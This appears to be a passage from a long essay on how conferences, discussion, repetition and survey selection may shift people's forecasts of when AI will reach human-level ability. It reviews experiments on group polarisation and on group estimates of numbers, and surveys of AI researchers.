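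### Hearing yourself say it

Both explanations concern what people learn from others, but a guest at a conference also spends much of her time stating her own view. Brauer and colleagues suspected that stating an opinion could by itself make it more extreme. They put 140 students in groups of four who broadly agreed on five political issues, such as a national health care system or cuts to the military budget. The students met in pairs, and each had thirty seconds to give an opinion on an assigned issue. A schedule separately controlled how often each student spoke about an issue (zero to six times) and how often the student heard someone else speak about it.

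Students became more extreme on the issues they had spoken about more often, especially in groups whose members adopted one another's arguments. In a second experiment, Brauer and colleagues told some groups to borrow arguments from one another and others to avoid doing so. Speaking repeatedly again had a larger effect in the groups that borrowed arguments.

People at a conference constantly ask one another for their timelines. By the third evening, the conference-goer may have said "early 2030s" a dozen times, each time with reasons she picked up from the previous conversation. She would then be more confident in that answer partly because she has kept repeating it, and discounting what other people told her would not correct for this.

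### Bets on football

Most polarisation experiments use questions that will never be settled, whereas a timeline forecast will eventually prove right or wrong. In an exception that Gabbay describes, 198 groups of three discussed bets on American football games. All three members of a group had picked the same team, and each had chosen to stake between $0 and $7. The bets used a point spread, so a bet on the favourite paid off only if that team won by more than a set margin. Bookmakers set this margin to make the two sides of the bet about equally likely to win.

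Among the groups that reached agreement, those that had picked the favourite raised their average stake after discussion, but those that had picked the underdog did not. Neither standard explanation predicts this difference, since both kinds of group had new arguments to share and the same reasons to look bold.

Gabbay's explanation is that people were betting on which team would beat the spread but discussed an easier question, which team would win. Supporters of the favourite had good reason to be confident about that, and the members with the middle and highest stakes had similar enough views to form a majority and raise the third member's stake. Underdog supporters often expected their team to lose the game, so discussion did not raise their stakes in the same way.

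Something like this could happen with AI timelines. People who set out to discuss whether AI will outperform people at nearly all non-physical work by 2030 may end up discussing the much easier question of whether AI is improving quickly, to which the answer has lately been yes. But a forecast for 2030 may already reflect fast progress, just as the spread already reflects the expectation that the favourite will probably win. In that case, agreeing that progress is fast is no reason to choose an earlier date.

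### The Colorado study and its counterexamples

The best-known study of polarisation outside the laboratory took place in Colorado in 2005. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie reported it in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). They recruited people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, screened them to make sure they fitted their city's reputation, and put them into ten groups of about six, each from a single city.

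The groups discussed whether the United States should join an international treaty on global warming, whether employers should practise affirmative action, and whether same-sex couples should be able to enter civil unions. Each person first gave an anonymous opinion on a ten-point scale. The group then discussed each question for about fifteen minutes and tried to reach a shared position. Afterwards, everyone gave another anonymous opinion.

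The liberal groups became more liberal on all three questions and the conservative groups more conservative. The gap between the cities widened, while disagreement within each group shrank. The largest change was on the climate treaty, where conservatives moved from close to neutral, at about 5, to clearly opposed, at about 3.

That last result does not fit the usual description of polarisation well, because people near the middle of a scale have hardly any leaning to exaggerate. The Colorado Springs groups were like-minded about politics in general, and discussion seems to have brought their view of the treaty into line with their other political views. Guests at an AI conference could influence one another in the same way. A newcomer who has no firm timeline, but shares the other guests' interests and their worries about AI, might adopt the date that seems to go with both.

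Ten groups from two cities is a small sample, and the participants had no briefing material and no moderator. Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised, have both. The organisers invite a random sample of the public and send them briefing papers that supporters of each side have checked. Participants discuss the issues in small groups with trained moderators and put questions to experts who disagree with one another. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, Fishkin and Kyu Hahn examined 21 of these polls, covering 2,601 combinations of group and issue. They found no general tendency for groups to move towards the nearer extreme, and if anything a faint tendency towards moderation.

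These results do not contradict the Colorado ones, since a random sample produces mixed groups. The mixture could prevent polarisation, or the materials and moderators could, or all of them together. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä separated these factors in *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015). They sorted Finnish volunteers by their views on immigration and randomly assigned them to like-minded groups, which they called enclaves, or to mixed ones. All the groups had a factual briefing, a moderator and rules for fair discussion. The enclaves did not polarise, and people who opposed immigration became more tolerant of it even when everyone in their group had started out opposed.

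The briefing may explain much of this result, since opponents of immigration could have learned facts from it that they would not have heard from one another. Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Grönlund came closer to isolating the effect of the rules in a 2019 experiment, in which some like-minded groups talked freely and others had a facilitator and rules of discussion. Opinions became more extreme in the free discussions but not in the facilitated ones. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, likewise conclude from recent work that like-minded groups need not polarise if the discussion has the right structure.

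An AI conference usually falls between the two designs. Its formal sessions may have a moderator and a sceptical speaker, but the long dinners are free discussions among people who chose to come. These people may also be friends, which could matter. Runyan's *The Group Risky Shift Effect as a Function of Affective Bonds* reports an experiment in which groups of friends settled on riskier gambles than groups of strangers. If the conference-goer's forecast moved mostly over dinner, the reassuring results from deliberative polls are weak evidence about her case.

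### Being there in person

Most of the conference-goer's new information was probably available in writing. Whether hearing it in person affected her is a separate question from whether the group was like-minded, and researchers have studied it with different kinds of experiments.

In *Ask in Person: You're Less Persuasive Than You Think Over Email* (2017), Mahdi Roghanizad and Vanessa Bohns had 45 people each ask ten strangers to fill in a short questionnaire. Half asked face to face and half by email, all using the same script. The two groups expected to do about equally well, but asking in person was 34 times as effective. Part of the gap arose because a stranger's email with a link looks suspicious. The pair's follow-up work suggested that the askers had overlooked this.

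The figure of 34 should not be applied to beliefs, because a person can agree to fill in a form as a favour without changing their mind about anything. But a guest at a small conference faces many requests that resemble favours, such as being asked to sign a statement or to agree that 2030 is about right, and these are awkward to refuse in person. Having said yes aloud, she may then go through the process that Brauer and colleagues describe.

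For *The Humanizing Voice* (2017), Juliana Schroeder, Michael Kardas and Nicholas Epley recorded people explaining their views on divisive subjects such as abortion. People who disagreed with a speaker rated the speaker as more thoughtful and rational if they heard the recording than if they read a transcript. Adding video made little further difference. In earlier work by Schroeder and Epley, recruiters similarly rated job candidates as more intelligent after hearing their pitch than after reading it.

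These experiments measured impressions of the speaker, not agreement with the speaker's view, but such impressions still matter when someone decides whom to trust. If the conference-goer has heard the believers in person and has only read the sceptics, she may rate the believers as better thinkers for a reason unrelated to their arguments. The effect could also correct a bias, if she has dismissed early forecasts for years because she had only read them in blog posts.

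The strongest evidence that a conversation can change minds for months comes from deep canvassing, in which canvassers ask people about their own experiences and listen without judging. A 2014 article in *Science* reported that the method had large and lasting effects on support for same-sex marriage, but the journal retracted it after David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found signs that the data were not genuine. Broockman and Kalla then ran an experiment in Miami, published as *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016). Canvassers spoke with 501 voters for about ten minutes, either about transgender people or, in the control group, about recycling. In follow-up surveys, voters who had discussed transgender people showed less prejudice than the control group, and the effect was still present three months later.

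In 2020, Kalla and Broockman reported three larger experiments that repeated the approach with 6,869 voters. In the first, on attitudes to immigrants, conversations that contained only arguments had no detectable effect. Otherwise identical conversations that also included an exchange of personal stories changed attitudes for at least four months. The effects were small, at 0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations across the three experiments. The same researchers also pooled 49 field experiments on ordinary campaign contact with voters in US general elections, and their best estimate of its effect on candidate choice was zero.

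This result is awkward for anyone who believes that a conference changed their mind through argument alone. Personal exchange with a nonjudgmental listener made these conversations effective, and a long conference dinner offers many chances for it. The comparison is imperfect, because prejudice differs from a forecast and someone who pays to attend an AI conference is more interested in the arguments than a voter who answers the door. A researcher who describes lying awake over what AI will mean for his children is likely to be sincere and memorable, but his story has a likelihood ratio close to 1, since he might worry just as much if the milestone were twenty years away.

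### Repetition

Repetition makes statements seem truer even to people who know better. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio, Nadia Brashier, Keith Payne and Elizabeth Marsh showed students a list of statements and later asked them to rate the truth of those statements and some new ones. Some were false, such as one that called the pleated skirt that Scots wear a "sari". A final test showed which facts each student knew. Students rated repeated statements as truer than new ones, including false statements that contradicted something they knew.

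Other teams have replicated the effect many times and found limits to it. Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber (2021) repeated statements up to 27 times and found that the second exposure increased belief the most, with each later one adding less. Emma Henderson, Daniel Simons and Dale Barr (2021) tested people immediately and after a day, a week and a month. The effect shrank steadily but had not quite disappeared after a month.

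When people hear one person repeat an opinion, they also tend to double-count it in judging how common it is. In experiments by Kimberlee Weaver and colleagues (2007), participants who heard one member of a group express the same opinion three times thought it was more common in the group than participants who heard it once. The effect was nearly as large as when three different people each expressed it.

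These results suggest that if a conference-goer hears the same date a dozen times over three days, the first few repetitions would produce most of the effect, which should weaken after she goes home. A forecast she writes down a month later would be less affected than one she writes on the plane. If someone moves to a city where everyone repeats the date every week, the effect would not have the same time to fade. However, the experiments used trivia and short statements, and the conference-goer has far more reason to think carefully about when AI will arrive than a student has to think carefully about trivia.

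### AI experts and safety arguments

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey experiment that tested persuasion on people who work in AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Two-thirds of the respondents were academic researchers, and about 9% worked on AI safety. They rated nine statements on a five-point scale, read a short passage, and then rated the statements again.

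The survey software randomly assigned each person one of four passages. One, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, summarised the case for worrying about advanced AI. Another came from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of very rapid progress in the near future. The third was Bill Joy's older warning about other technologies. The fourth, a news article on preventing misuse of AI, served as a baseline because it did not mention artificial general intelligence or human extinction.

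Concern about catastrophic risk rose slightly after respondents read the passages, but the change was not statistically significant for any passage. Respondents found Russell's passage the most convincing, but it did not measurably change their views more than the others did.

These results do not show that AI experts cannot be persuaded in writing. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage. Comparing the final ratings for two passages would reliably detect only a difference of about one point on the five-point scale, which would be a large effect for less than five minutes of reading. Comparing how much each person changed would detect somewhat smaller differences. Field also notes that people who were already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, and they had probably met the arguments before. There was no later follow-up.

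The experiment provides even less evidence about timelines. The statement closest to a timeline question was that artificial general intelligence is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and 42% of participants agreed with it before reading. Someone could move from agreeing to disagreeing because they now expect it sooner, or because they have decided that something forty years away is worth worrying about. No group heard the same arguments in conversation either, so the experiment cannot show whether talking with Russell would have persuaded people more than reading his essay did. The written debate between superforecasters and domain experts, discussed later, lasted far longer and included numerical forecasts.

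### Attitudes and dated forecasts

Almost all of these experiments measured attitudes, acceptable risks or compliance. A shift on those measures shows that discussion or contact influenced people, but rarely whether it made them more accurate, because questions such as how to rate Charles de Gaulle have no correct answer. *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk* explains that researchers on group decisions distinguish tasks with a demonstrable answer from judgmental tasks, where nobody can prove their preference right. Polarisation is typical of judgmental tasks. An AI timeline question will eventually have a right answer, but nobody can demonstrate it now, so in discussion it probably behaves much like a judgmental task.

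Dates also lack a neutral point. On a scale from −3 to +3, a group that moves away from zero has become more extreme. On a timeline, 2030 could be extreme and 2045 moderate, or 2045 could itself be extreme among people who have watched recent progress. The theory predicts movement away from neutral, so its prediction is clear only once someone has decided what the group regards as the ordinary view. In a sceptical university department, that may be 2045, and discussion could push forecasts later.

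There is some evidence that discussion also shifts beliefs about probability. Lamm and colleagues cite an analysis by Willem Doise in which people estimated, from 0% to 100%, how likely various events were, and their estimates became more extreme after discussion. Estimating a probability is closer to forecasting than rating a politician is. However, moving from 70% to 80% is an improvement only if the event is very likely. To find out whether discussion more often improves estimates or makes them worse, researchers need questions whose answers they can check, as in experiments where groups estimate numbers.

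## Experiments on group estimates of numbers

A timeline forecast is a numerical estimate, like a guess at the height of the Eiffel Tower. Researchers have used such guesses to test whether people become more accurate after they hear what others think. The results depend on who influences whom, and on whether accuracy is measured for the group's average or for its individual members. Someone reading a poll of the conference guests would care about the average, while the conference-goer wants to know whether her own forecast improved.

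### Seeing other people's answers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested 144 students in Zurich in groups of twelve. The students sat in separate cubicles and estimated facts such as the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for every answer within 40% of the truth, with more for closer ones. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's answers or, in a control condition, nothing.

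When students saw other people's answers, the spread of estimates narrowed sharply, but the group's collective error barely changed. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. One measure of this is the number of answers above the truth or the number below it, whichever is smaller, which is at most six for twelve people. Seeing others' answers lowered that number by about one. Even so, these students gained confidence compared with the control condition.

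Anyone who consults attendees after a conference could mistake their agreement for knowledge. If their forecasts ranged from 2027 to 2050 on the first day and from 2028 to 2034 on the last, they may have learned something, but merely seeing one another's dates would also narrow the range.

In the same experiment, a few enormous guesses pulled the average far from the truth. The true number of murders was 198. The students' first answers had an average of 838 and a median of 170. Timeline forecasts often have a long tail of late dates, so their average can also be later than most of the individual forecasts.

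### The average and the people behind it

A simple identity connects the two kinds of accuracy:

average squared error of the individuals = squared error of their average + variance of their estimates

If the spread of estimates narrows and their average stays equally wrong, the typical individual must have become more accurate. This happened in Zurich, according to a re-analysis by Farrell cited in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018).

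A group's average estimate can become less accurate while its members' estimates become more accurate on average. At the dinner table described earlier, the host began at 2028, the conference-goer at 2034 and the economist at 2046, and repeated averaging eventually brought all three to 2034. The group's average therefore moved from 2036 to 2034. If the milestone arrives in 2040, the error of that average grew from four years to six, while the members' average error fell from eight years to six.

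| | Before dinner | After dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the average | 16 | 36 |
| Variance of the three forecasts | 56 | 0 |
| Average squared error of the three people | 72 | 36 |

The average estimate went from four years off to six years off, but the average squared error of the three individual estimates halved. All of that improvement came from the host, whose error fell from twelve years to six. The other two people were six years off both before and after.

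Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, re-analysed 2,236 trials from six earlier papers, including the Zurich experiment. The spread of estimates narrowed in 90% of the trials. People who revised their estimates were usually more likely to improve than to get worse, even when their group's average had become less accurate. However, in groups where one person had far more connections than the others, people who revised were no more likely to improve than to get worse when the average became less accurate. People who had been the most accurate on other questions also tended to benefit from hearing from the group.

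That is a reason for the conference-goer not to dismiss what she heard, but it doesn't guarantee that any one person's estimate will improve. If the milestone arrives in 2046, the economist's estimate was exactly right before dinner and twelve years off afterwards.

### Equal and centralised networks

In an experiment published in 2017, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola tested how the pattern of connections between people affects a group's estimates. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the calories in a plate of food or the number of candies in a jar. Most participants joined networks of 40. They first answered alone, then twice saw the average answer of the people they were connected to and revised their own. In the equal networks, everyone had the same number of connections, while in the centralised ones, one randomly chosen person had many more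 than anyone else. A control group revised its answers without seeing anyone else's.

In the equal networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43%, the average person's error by 23%, and the error of the group's average by 10%. In the control group, the average person's error fell by only 3%, and the group's average did not measurably improve.

The DeGroot model predicts no change in the average if everyone has equal influence. The average improved because people with accurate first answers revised them less, and so pulled the others' answers towards their own. Accurate people often started closer to their neighbours' average, but they revised less even after the researchers allowed for this.

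In the centralised networks, the average did not reliably improve. Its error fell by 43% when the central person's first answer would pull the group towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it would pull the group away. A conference with a famous keynote speaker probably resembles these networks more than the equal ones. However, organisers do not choose speakers at random, and may choose someone for knowledge of AI, a bold forecast, or both.

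Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement like the one in the equal networks. But that improvement may not be reliable. In a later experiment with 100 groups, described below, exchanging numbers brought the average closer to the truth in only 45% of cases. Exchanging numbers seems to help only if accurate people resist changing their estimates, and nobody knows whether people with accurate AI timelines do. A guest may stick to 2030 because he knows a great deal, or because he has built his career around that date.

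### One-minute discussions in Buenos Aires

People in those experiments saw numbers without reasons. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires in which people could talk to each other. The 5,180 participants first answered eight questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five with people seated nearby and tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

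Only 280 groups of five handed in complete answers, so the main comparison covers 1,400 people. The average of four group answers, each reached after a minute of discussion, had 49% less error than the average of the 1,400 answers people gave before the discussion.

A second chance to think does not explain this, because second answers reduced the crowd's error by less than 3% on the four questions that nobody discussed. On the discussed questions, the average person's own error fell by 31%. But a single group's answer was not measurably better than the plain average of its five members' first answers. The advantage appeared only when the researchers averaged the answers of three or more groups.

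Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together but moved the averages of different groups further apart, which Navajas and colleagues compare to group polarisation. After talking for a minute, the five people in a group largely shared the same error. That error differed from group to group, so averaging across groups cancelled some of it.

Navajas and colleagues used this to find a better way of sampling the audience. They compared the second answers of people from the same groups with those of an equal number of people who each came from a different group. Taking one person per group reduced the error by a further 26% on average. The second answers of five people from five different groups did better than the first answers of the entire auditorium.

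The formula for effective sample size shows why. If discussion leaves the errors of group members with a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), five people from one group count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent opinions, whereas five people from separate groups count as five if the groups' errors are unrelated. Each of those five has also heard from four others, so their estimates draw on some of the knowledge of 25 people.

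The groups did more than average their numbers. The researchers simulated seven simple rules, such as taking the median or following the most confident member, and the real groups were more accurate than all seven. When 100 students repeated the experiment in a laboratory, they said that sharing arguments had contributed most to their agreement. The students may have overstated the role of argument, but AI models show a similar pattern. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), models estimated the number of plastic disks in a jar. Their estimates became more accurate after they saw one another's numbers, and improved further after discussion.

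The conference-goer attended only one event, so her forecast took on that event's error. To apply the lesson from Buenos Aires, she could ask one guest from each of several meetings for a forecast. This would help much less if the same people had spoken at all of them.

### When discussion helps the average

Discussion improved the average estimate in Buenos Aires, but it does not always do so. Becker and colleagues explain the mixed results by treating an informal conversation as a centralised network. Some people talk more or persuade better, so one person can have extra influence even if the group has no leader.

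Suppose that person's estimate is H and the other N − 1 members average L. After the discussion, the group's average is

new average = C × H + (1 − C) × L

where C is the influential person's weight. With C = 1/N, everyone counts equally and the average stays where it was. A larger C moves it towards H. If the truth lies on the same side of the original average as H, the group gets closer to it, unless the average moves more than twice the distance to the truth and ends up further away on the other side. If the truth lies on the opposite side from H, the group gets worse.

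Suppose also that every member is equally likely to be the influential one and that the average does not overshoot in this way. The probability that discussion helps is then the share of members whose estimates lie on the same side of the average as the truth. Becker and colleagues call this share φ (phi). Discussion should usually improve the average when φ is above one half and harm it when φ is below.

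If five guests forecast 2028, 2029, 2030, 2032 and 2061, their average is 2036, which is later than four of the five forecasts. φ is 0.8 if the milestone arrives before 2036 and 0.2 if it arrives after. In the table, the leading guest has a weight of 0.4, which moves the average a quarter of the way towards that guest's forecast. Without discussion, the average would be four years off if the milestone arrived in either 2032 or 2040.

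| Forecast of the guest who leads | New average | Error if the milestone arrives in 2032 | Error if it arrives in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2034.0 | 2.0 years | 6.0 years |
| 2029 | 2034.25 | 2.25 years | 5.75 years |
| 2030 | 2034.5 | 2.5 years | 5.5 years |
| 2032 | 2035.0 | 3.0 years | 5.0 years |
| 2061 | 2042.25 | 10.25 years | 2.25 years |

Four of the five possible leaders make the average more accurate if the true date is 2032, but four of the five make it less accurate if the true date is 2040. Nobody in the group can tell which case they are in, because φ depends on the date they are trying to forecast.

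φ also measures how often discussion helps, not by how much. If the milestone arrives in 2032, the guest who says 2061 does so much damage that the average error across the five possible leaders is still four years, no better than without discussion. If it arrives in 2040, the average error rises to 4.9 years. The heuristic also fails when the original average is nearly right. If the milestone arrives in the middle of 2035, the group was only half a year off, and a leader who says 2028 would drag it well past the truth.

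The guests can, however, predict that the average will probably move earlier, because four of the five possible leaders would move it that way whatever the true date is. Because of the long tail of late dates, a group's average may tend to move earlier after discussion even if nobody brings new evidence or admires early dates.

Becker and colleagues publicly registered their predictions, then tested the heuristic in an experiment with 4,000 people in 200 groups of twenty. Half of the groups discussed a question in a chatroom for three minutes, and the other half only exchanged numbers. The researchers chose questions, such as the auction price of a Picasso painting, so that φ would sometimes be above one half and sometimes below it.

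| Change in the group's average | Majority on the true side (φ above ½) | Majority on the other side (φ below ½) |
|---|---|---|
| Improved after discussion | 69% of groups | 40% of groups |
| Improved after exchanging numbers | 49% of groups | 44% of groups |

The 40% figure comes from fewer than fifty groups, so it could be random variation around 50%. However, the researchers' re-analysis of earlier data on discussion gave similar figures of 66% and 36%, both clearly different from 50%. The test of the proposed cause was less conclusive. Groups improved more often when their most talkative member's first estimate was on the true side, but the data could not confirm that φ matters more when a few people dominate the conversation. Talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones.

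### From trivia to timelines

All of these experiments used questions whose answers the researchers could look up, and people often have some sense of how well they know such facts. But nobody at an AI conference has had enough of their earlier forecasts of the milestone scored to learn when to trust their own confidence.

The researchers also grouped people at random online and by seat in Buenos Aires, without regard to their answers to questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Guests at an AI conference, however, may be there partly because of their timelines, so their errors may be in the same direction. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how social influence in a biased crowd can concentrate estimates around the wrong value, which gives an impression of agreement. Averaging several conferences would not remove the error if they all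 attracted the same kind of guest.

The conversations lasted one to three minutes, while the conference lasted three days. More time lets people explain their reasons and question one another, which could make discussion more useful than it was in the laboratory. It also gives a persuasive host more opportunities to influence everyone else. Becker and colleagues suspect that status and group norms have a stronger effect in real organisations than among the anonymous strangers they studied.

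Pilgrim and Becker give a formula that can take some of these differences into account. If a person's error is independent of the group's, the best weight to put on their own estimate is

own weight = group variance / (own variance + group variance)

where the variances describe how far each estimate tends to fall from the truth. Suppose the conference-goer's forecasts have a standard error of eight years and the average of the room has one of four. She should give her own forecast a weight of 16/(64 + 16), or 20%. With her forecast at 2034 and the room's average at 2030, she should move to about 2030.8.

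If she thinks the guest list could have biased the room's average by about eight years in either direction, she should add 64 to the average's variance. Her own weight then rises to 80/(64 + 80), or 56%, and her new forecast is about 2032.2. If she knows which way the guest list leans, she should correct the room's average before combining it with her own forecast. If she had already read the same essays as the other guests, their errors are not independent of hers, and the formula does not apply as it stands. Even if the errors are independent, she would need to have learned something from the guests besides their dates to justify moving all the way to 2030.

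## Surveys: who is asked, who answers and whom they follow

To correct the average view at a conference, the conference-goer needs to know how far the selection of attendees skews it, and in which direction. Surveys give her some idea, because researchers have put the same questions to people at AI conferences and to AI researchers in general. But survey respondents are also a selected group, since someone decides whom to ask and only some of those people answer. Some of the answers also repeat other people's views.

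### Do experts forecast too early?

In the 2010s, AI Impacts argued that AI researchers make more optimistic forecasts than randomly chosen people would if they were equally well informed, because optimists are more likely to enter the field. The argument applies only to forecasts that rest on personal judgment, since temperament has less influence on forecasts made with an explicit method that others can check.

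The main evidence was that people working on AGI gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers. People outside the field gave dates several decades later still, though those samples were small and hard to classify. Because expertise could explain some of these differences, AI Impacts treated them as a rough upper limit on the bias. It assigned most of the bias to the more optimistic groups because they were smaller.

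A hypothetical example shows why group size matters. Suppose one AI researcher in ten works on AGI and expects human-level AI in 2040, while the other nine expect it in 2060. The average forecast is 2058. If that average is right, the AGI researcher's forecast is 18 years too early and the others' is only two years too late. If human-level AI instead arrives in 2035, the AGI researcher's forecast is five years too late and the others' is 25. Optimism may have drawn that person into AGI research in both cases, but in the second it made the forecast more accurate.

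Recent progress looks more like the second case. In late 2023, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, and OpenAI's models solved one in September 2026. AI Impacts' conclusion that published forecasts run early "by roughly decades" looks wrong for milestones like this one. It could still prove right for human-level AI, but a forecast of 2045 would be two decades too early only if human-level AI arrived around 2065, well after the median dates that experts and superforecasters gave in 2026. The claim about who enters the field is less affected, because it concerns how people reached their forecasts, not whether the forecasts were right.

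### People who attend AI conferences

AGI-09, a 2009 conference for researchers pursuing general rather than specialised AI, should have been an extreme case of this selection. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel gave its attendees a paper survey. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that 21 people responded, that their answers were not anonymous, and that the response rate is unknown. The respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would pass an exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, pass the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to be taken for a person) by 2040, and do Nobel-quality research by 2045. AI could pass such an exam years before 2030, so even this group was too cautious about that milestone.

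Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed a similar conference in 2011 and received 35 answers, a response rate of 41%. The median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050, although many of the same people had attended AGI-09. This survey was anonymous, which could matter if people at AGI-09 felt pressure to sound optimistic in front of colleagues. But the questions also differed, and in samples this small a few people can shift the median.

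Müller and Bostrom's own survey is more useful for measuring how the choice of whom to survey biases the results, because they sent the same questionnaire to four groups, about 550 people in all. They asked when AI would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

| Group | When they received the survey | Response | Median 50% date | Follow-up of people who did not answer |
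|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | Over a year after the event | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 11 approached, 1 replied |
| Two AGI conferences in Oxford | About ten days after the events | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | None |
| Greek association of published AI researchers | April 2013 | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 | None |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | May 2013 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 17 approached, 2 replied |

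The people from the AGI conferences gave a date ten years earlier than the most-cited authors did, about half the gap that AI Impacts found. Everyone answered the same questions, so wording cannot explain the difference. Social immersion might, because the conference group had spent several days together less than two weeks before answering. But nobody surveyed them before they travelled to Oxford, so we cannot separate the effect of who attended from any effect of attending.

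The AGI group also had the highest response rate, perhaps because Müller and Bostrom had hosted the conferences and the attendees knew them. It made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who answered. The median for the whole survey was 2040, the same as this group's, while the medians of the other three were 2048 or 2050. Weighting the four medians by the number of people invited gives roughly 2048. The high response rate, usually a sign of a good survey, here gave the most self-selected group more influence over the result.

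Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought human-level AI unlikely would not respond. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI, had been a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference and refused to take part, writing, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To check for this bias, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of the groups and pressed them by personal email. Three answered. The two from the group of most-cited authors expected human-level AI about 25 years earlier than their group's median, while the philosophy attendee gave a date later than that group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that the missing answers would have been later, but 25 of the 28 still did not answer, and anyone who felt as Dreyfus did would probably be among them.

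Answers to other questions suggest that people at the AGI conferences had more views in common than an early date. When asked which research approaches would contribute most, 46% of them chose whole brain emulation (copying the structure of a brain in software), while none of the most-cited authors did. The AGI group also thought it 90% likely that AI would greatly surpass people within 30 years of reaching the milestone, compared with 50% for the most-cited authors. Views that cluster like this may come from common sources, in which case the 72 answers contain much less information than 72 independent answers would. However, Müller and Bostrom found no relevant link between the approaches people favoured and the dates they gave.

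Some conferences attract people with long AI timelines. AI@50, a 2006 meeting at Dartmouth College, drew many prominent AI researchers, and attendees voted on the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 answers, 41% were "more than 50 years" and 41% were "never". Someone who attended AI@50 and then AGI-09 three years later would have heard very different expert opinions.

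The conference-goer could use the ten-year gap to correct the room's average of 2030 in at least two ways. She could add ten years, which gives 2040, or she could scale the room's forecast. The AGI group thought the milestone was about 27 years away and the most-cited authors thought it was about 37, so the AGI group's estimate was roughly three-quarters as long. If she attends in 2026 and the same ratio applies to the room, its four years become a little over five, and the corrected date is 2031. Scaling seems more sensible now that many forecasts are short, since a fixed correction of one or two decades would outweigh anything the guests know. Either correction is too large if the early dates partly reflect expertise.

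### Surveys of published researchers

Another way to avoid sampling from a conference's guest list is to ask everyone who publishes in the field. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, NIPS and ICML. It offered payment and left the subject out of the invitation, so that people with strong views on AI timelines would have no special reason to open it. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 (21%) responded. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, by 2061.

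That is later than any of Müller and Bostrom's groups predicted, but it doesn't show that those groups were biased, because doing every task better than people is much harder than matching a typical person in most professions. A better comparison is a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, who asked other AI and robotics experts nearly the same question as Müller and Bostrom. Their medians were 2061 and 2065, within a few years of the machine-learning researchers' answer.

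Grace and colleagues checked for non-response bias by collecting public information on 399 researchers who had not answered. These researchers differed little from the respondents in citations, seniority, gender or country of origin. The check cannot detect a difference in timelines. Suppose half of all researchers expect the milestone within 40 years and 28% of them respond, while only 14% of the other half do. The overall response rate would still be 21%, and the two halves could match on all four traits, but two-thirds of the answers would come from the half with earlier timelines.

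The 2016 data also allow a rough test of whether expertise produces early forecasts. If it did, one might expect more senior or more cited researchers to give earlier dates, but neither seniority nor citations predicted a person's forecast. The region where they had studied as an undergraduate did predict it. People who had studied in Asia gave a 50% date 30 years away, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. Both groups expected AI to be able to drive a truck in a little over ten years, but they were 64 years apart on the automation of all jobs. It is hard to see what evidence about AI could explain the 44-year gap in 50% dates between people in the same field. The groups may have absorbed different assumptions from the people around them, though the survey did not test this.

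This counts against expertise only within machine learning. Many citations for work on image recognition may be weak evidence that a person understands the prospects of general AI, and someone who has spent years on that question could still know more.

Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. The year by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but fell to 2047 in the 2023 survey. That survey covered six publication venues instead of two and had about four times as many respondents, but Grace and colleagues found that the extra venues made no notable difference to opinion. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and two public letters about the dangers of AI received wide attention.

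Researchers had good reason to update on those models, but they revised their forecasts for specific abilities far less than their forecast for AI in general. Across 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry, the 50% date moved earlier by an average of one year, and for 11 tasks it moved later. If the new models had changed researchers' minds through concrete evidence about what AI could do, one might have expected the forecasts for these tasks to move more.

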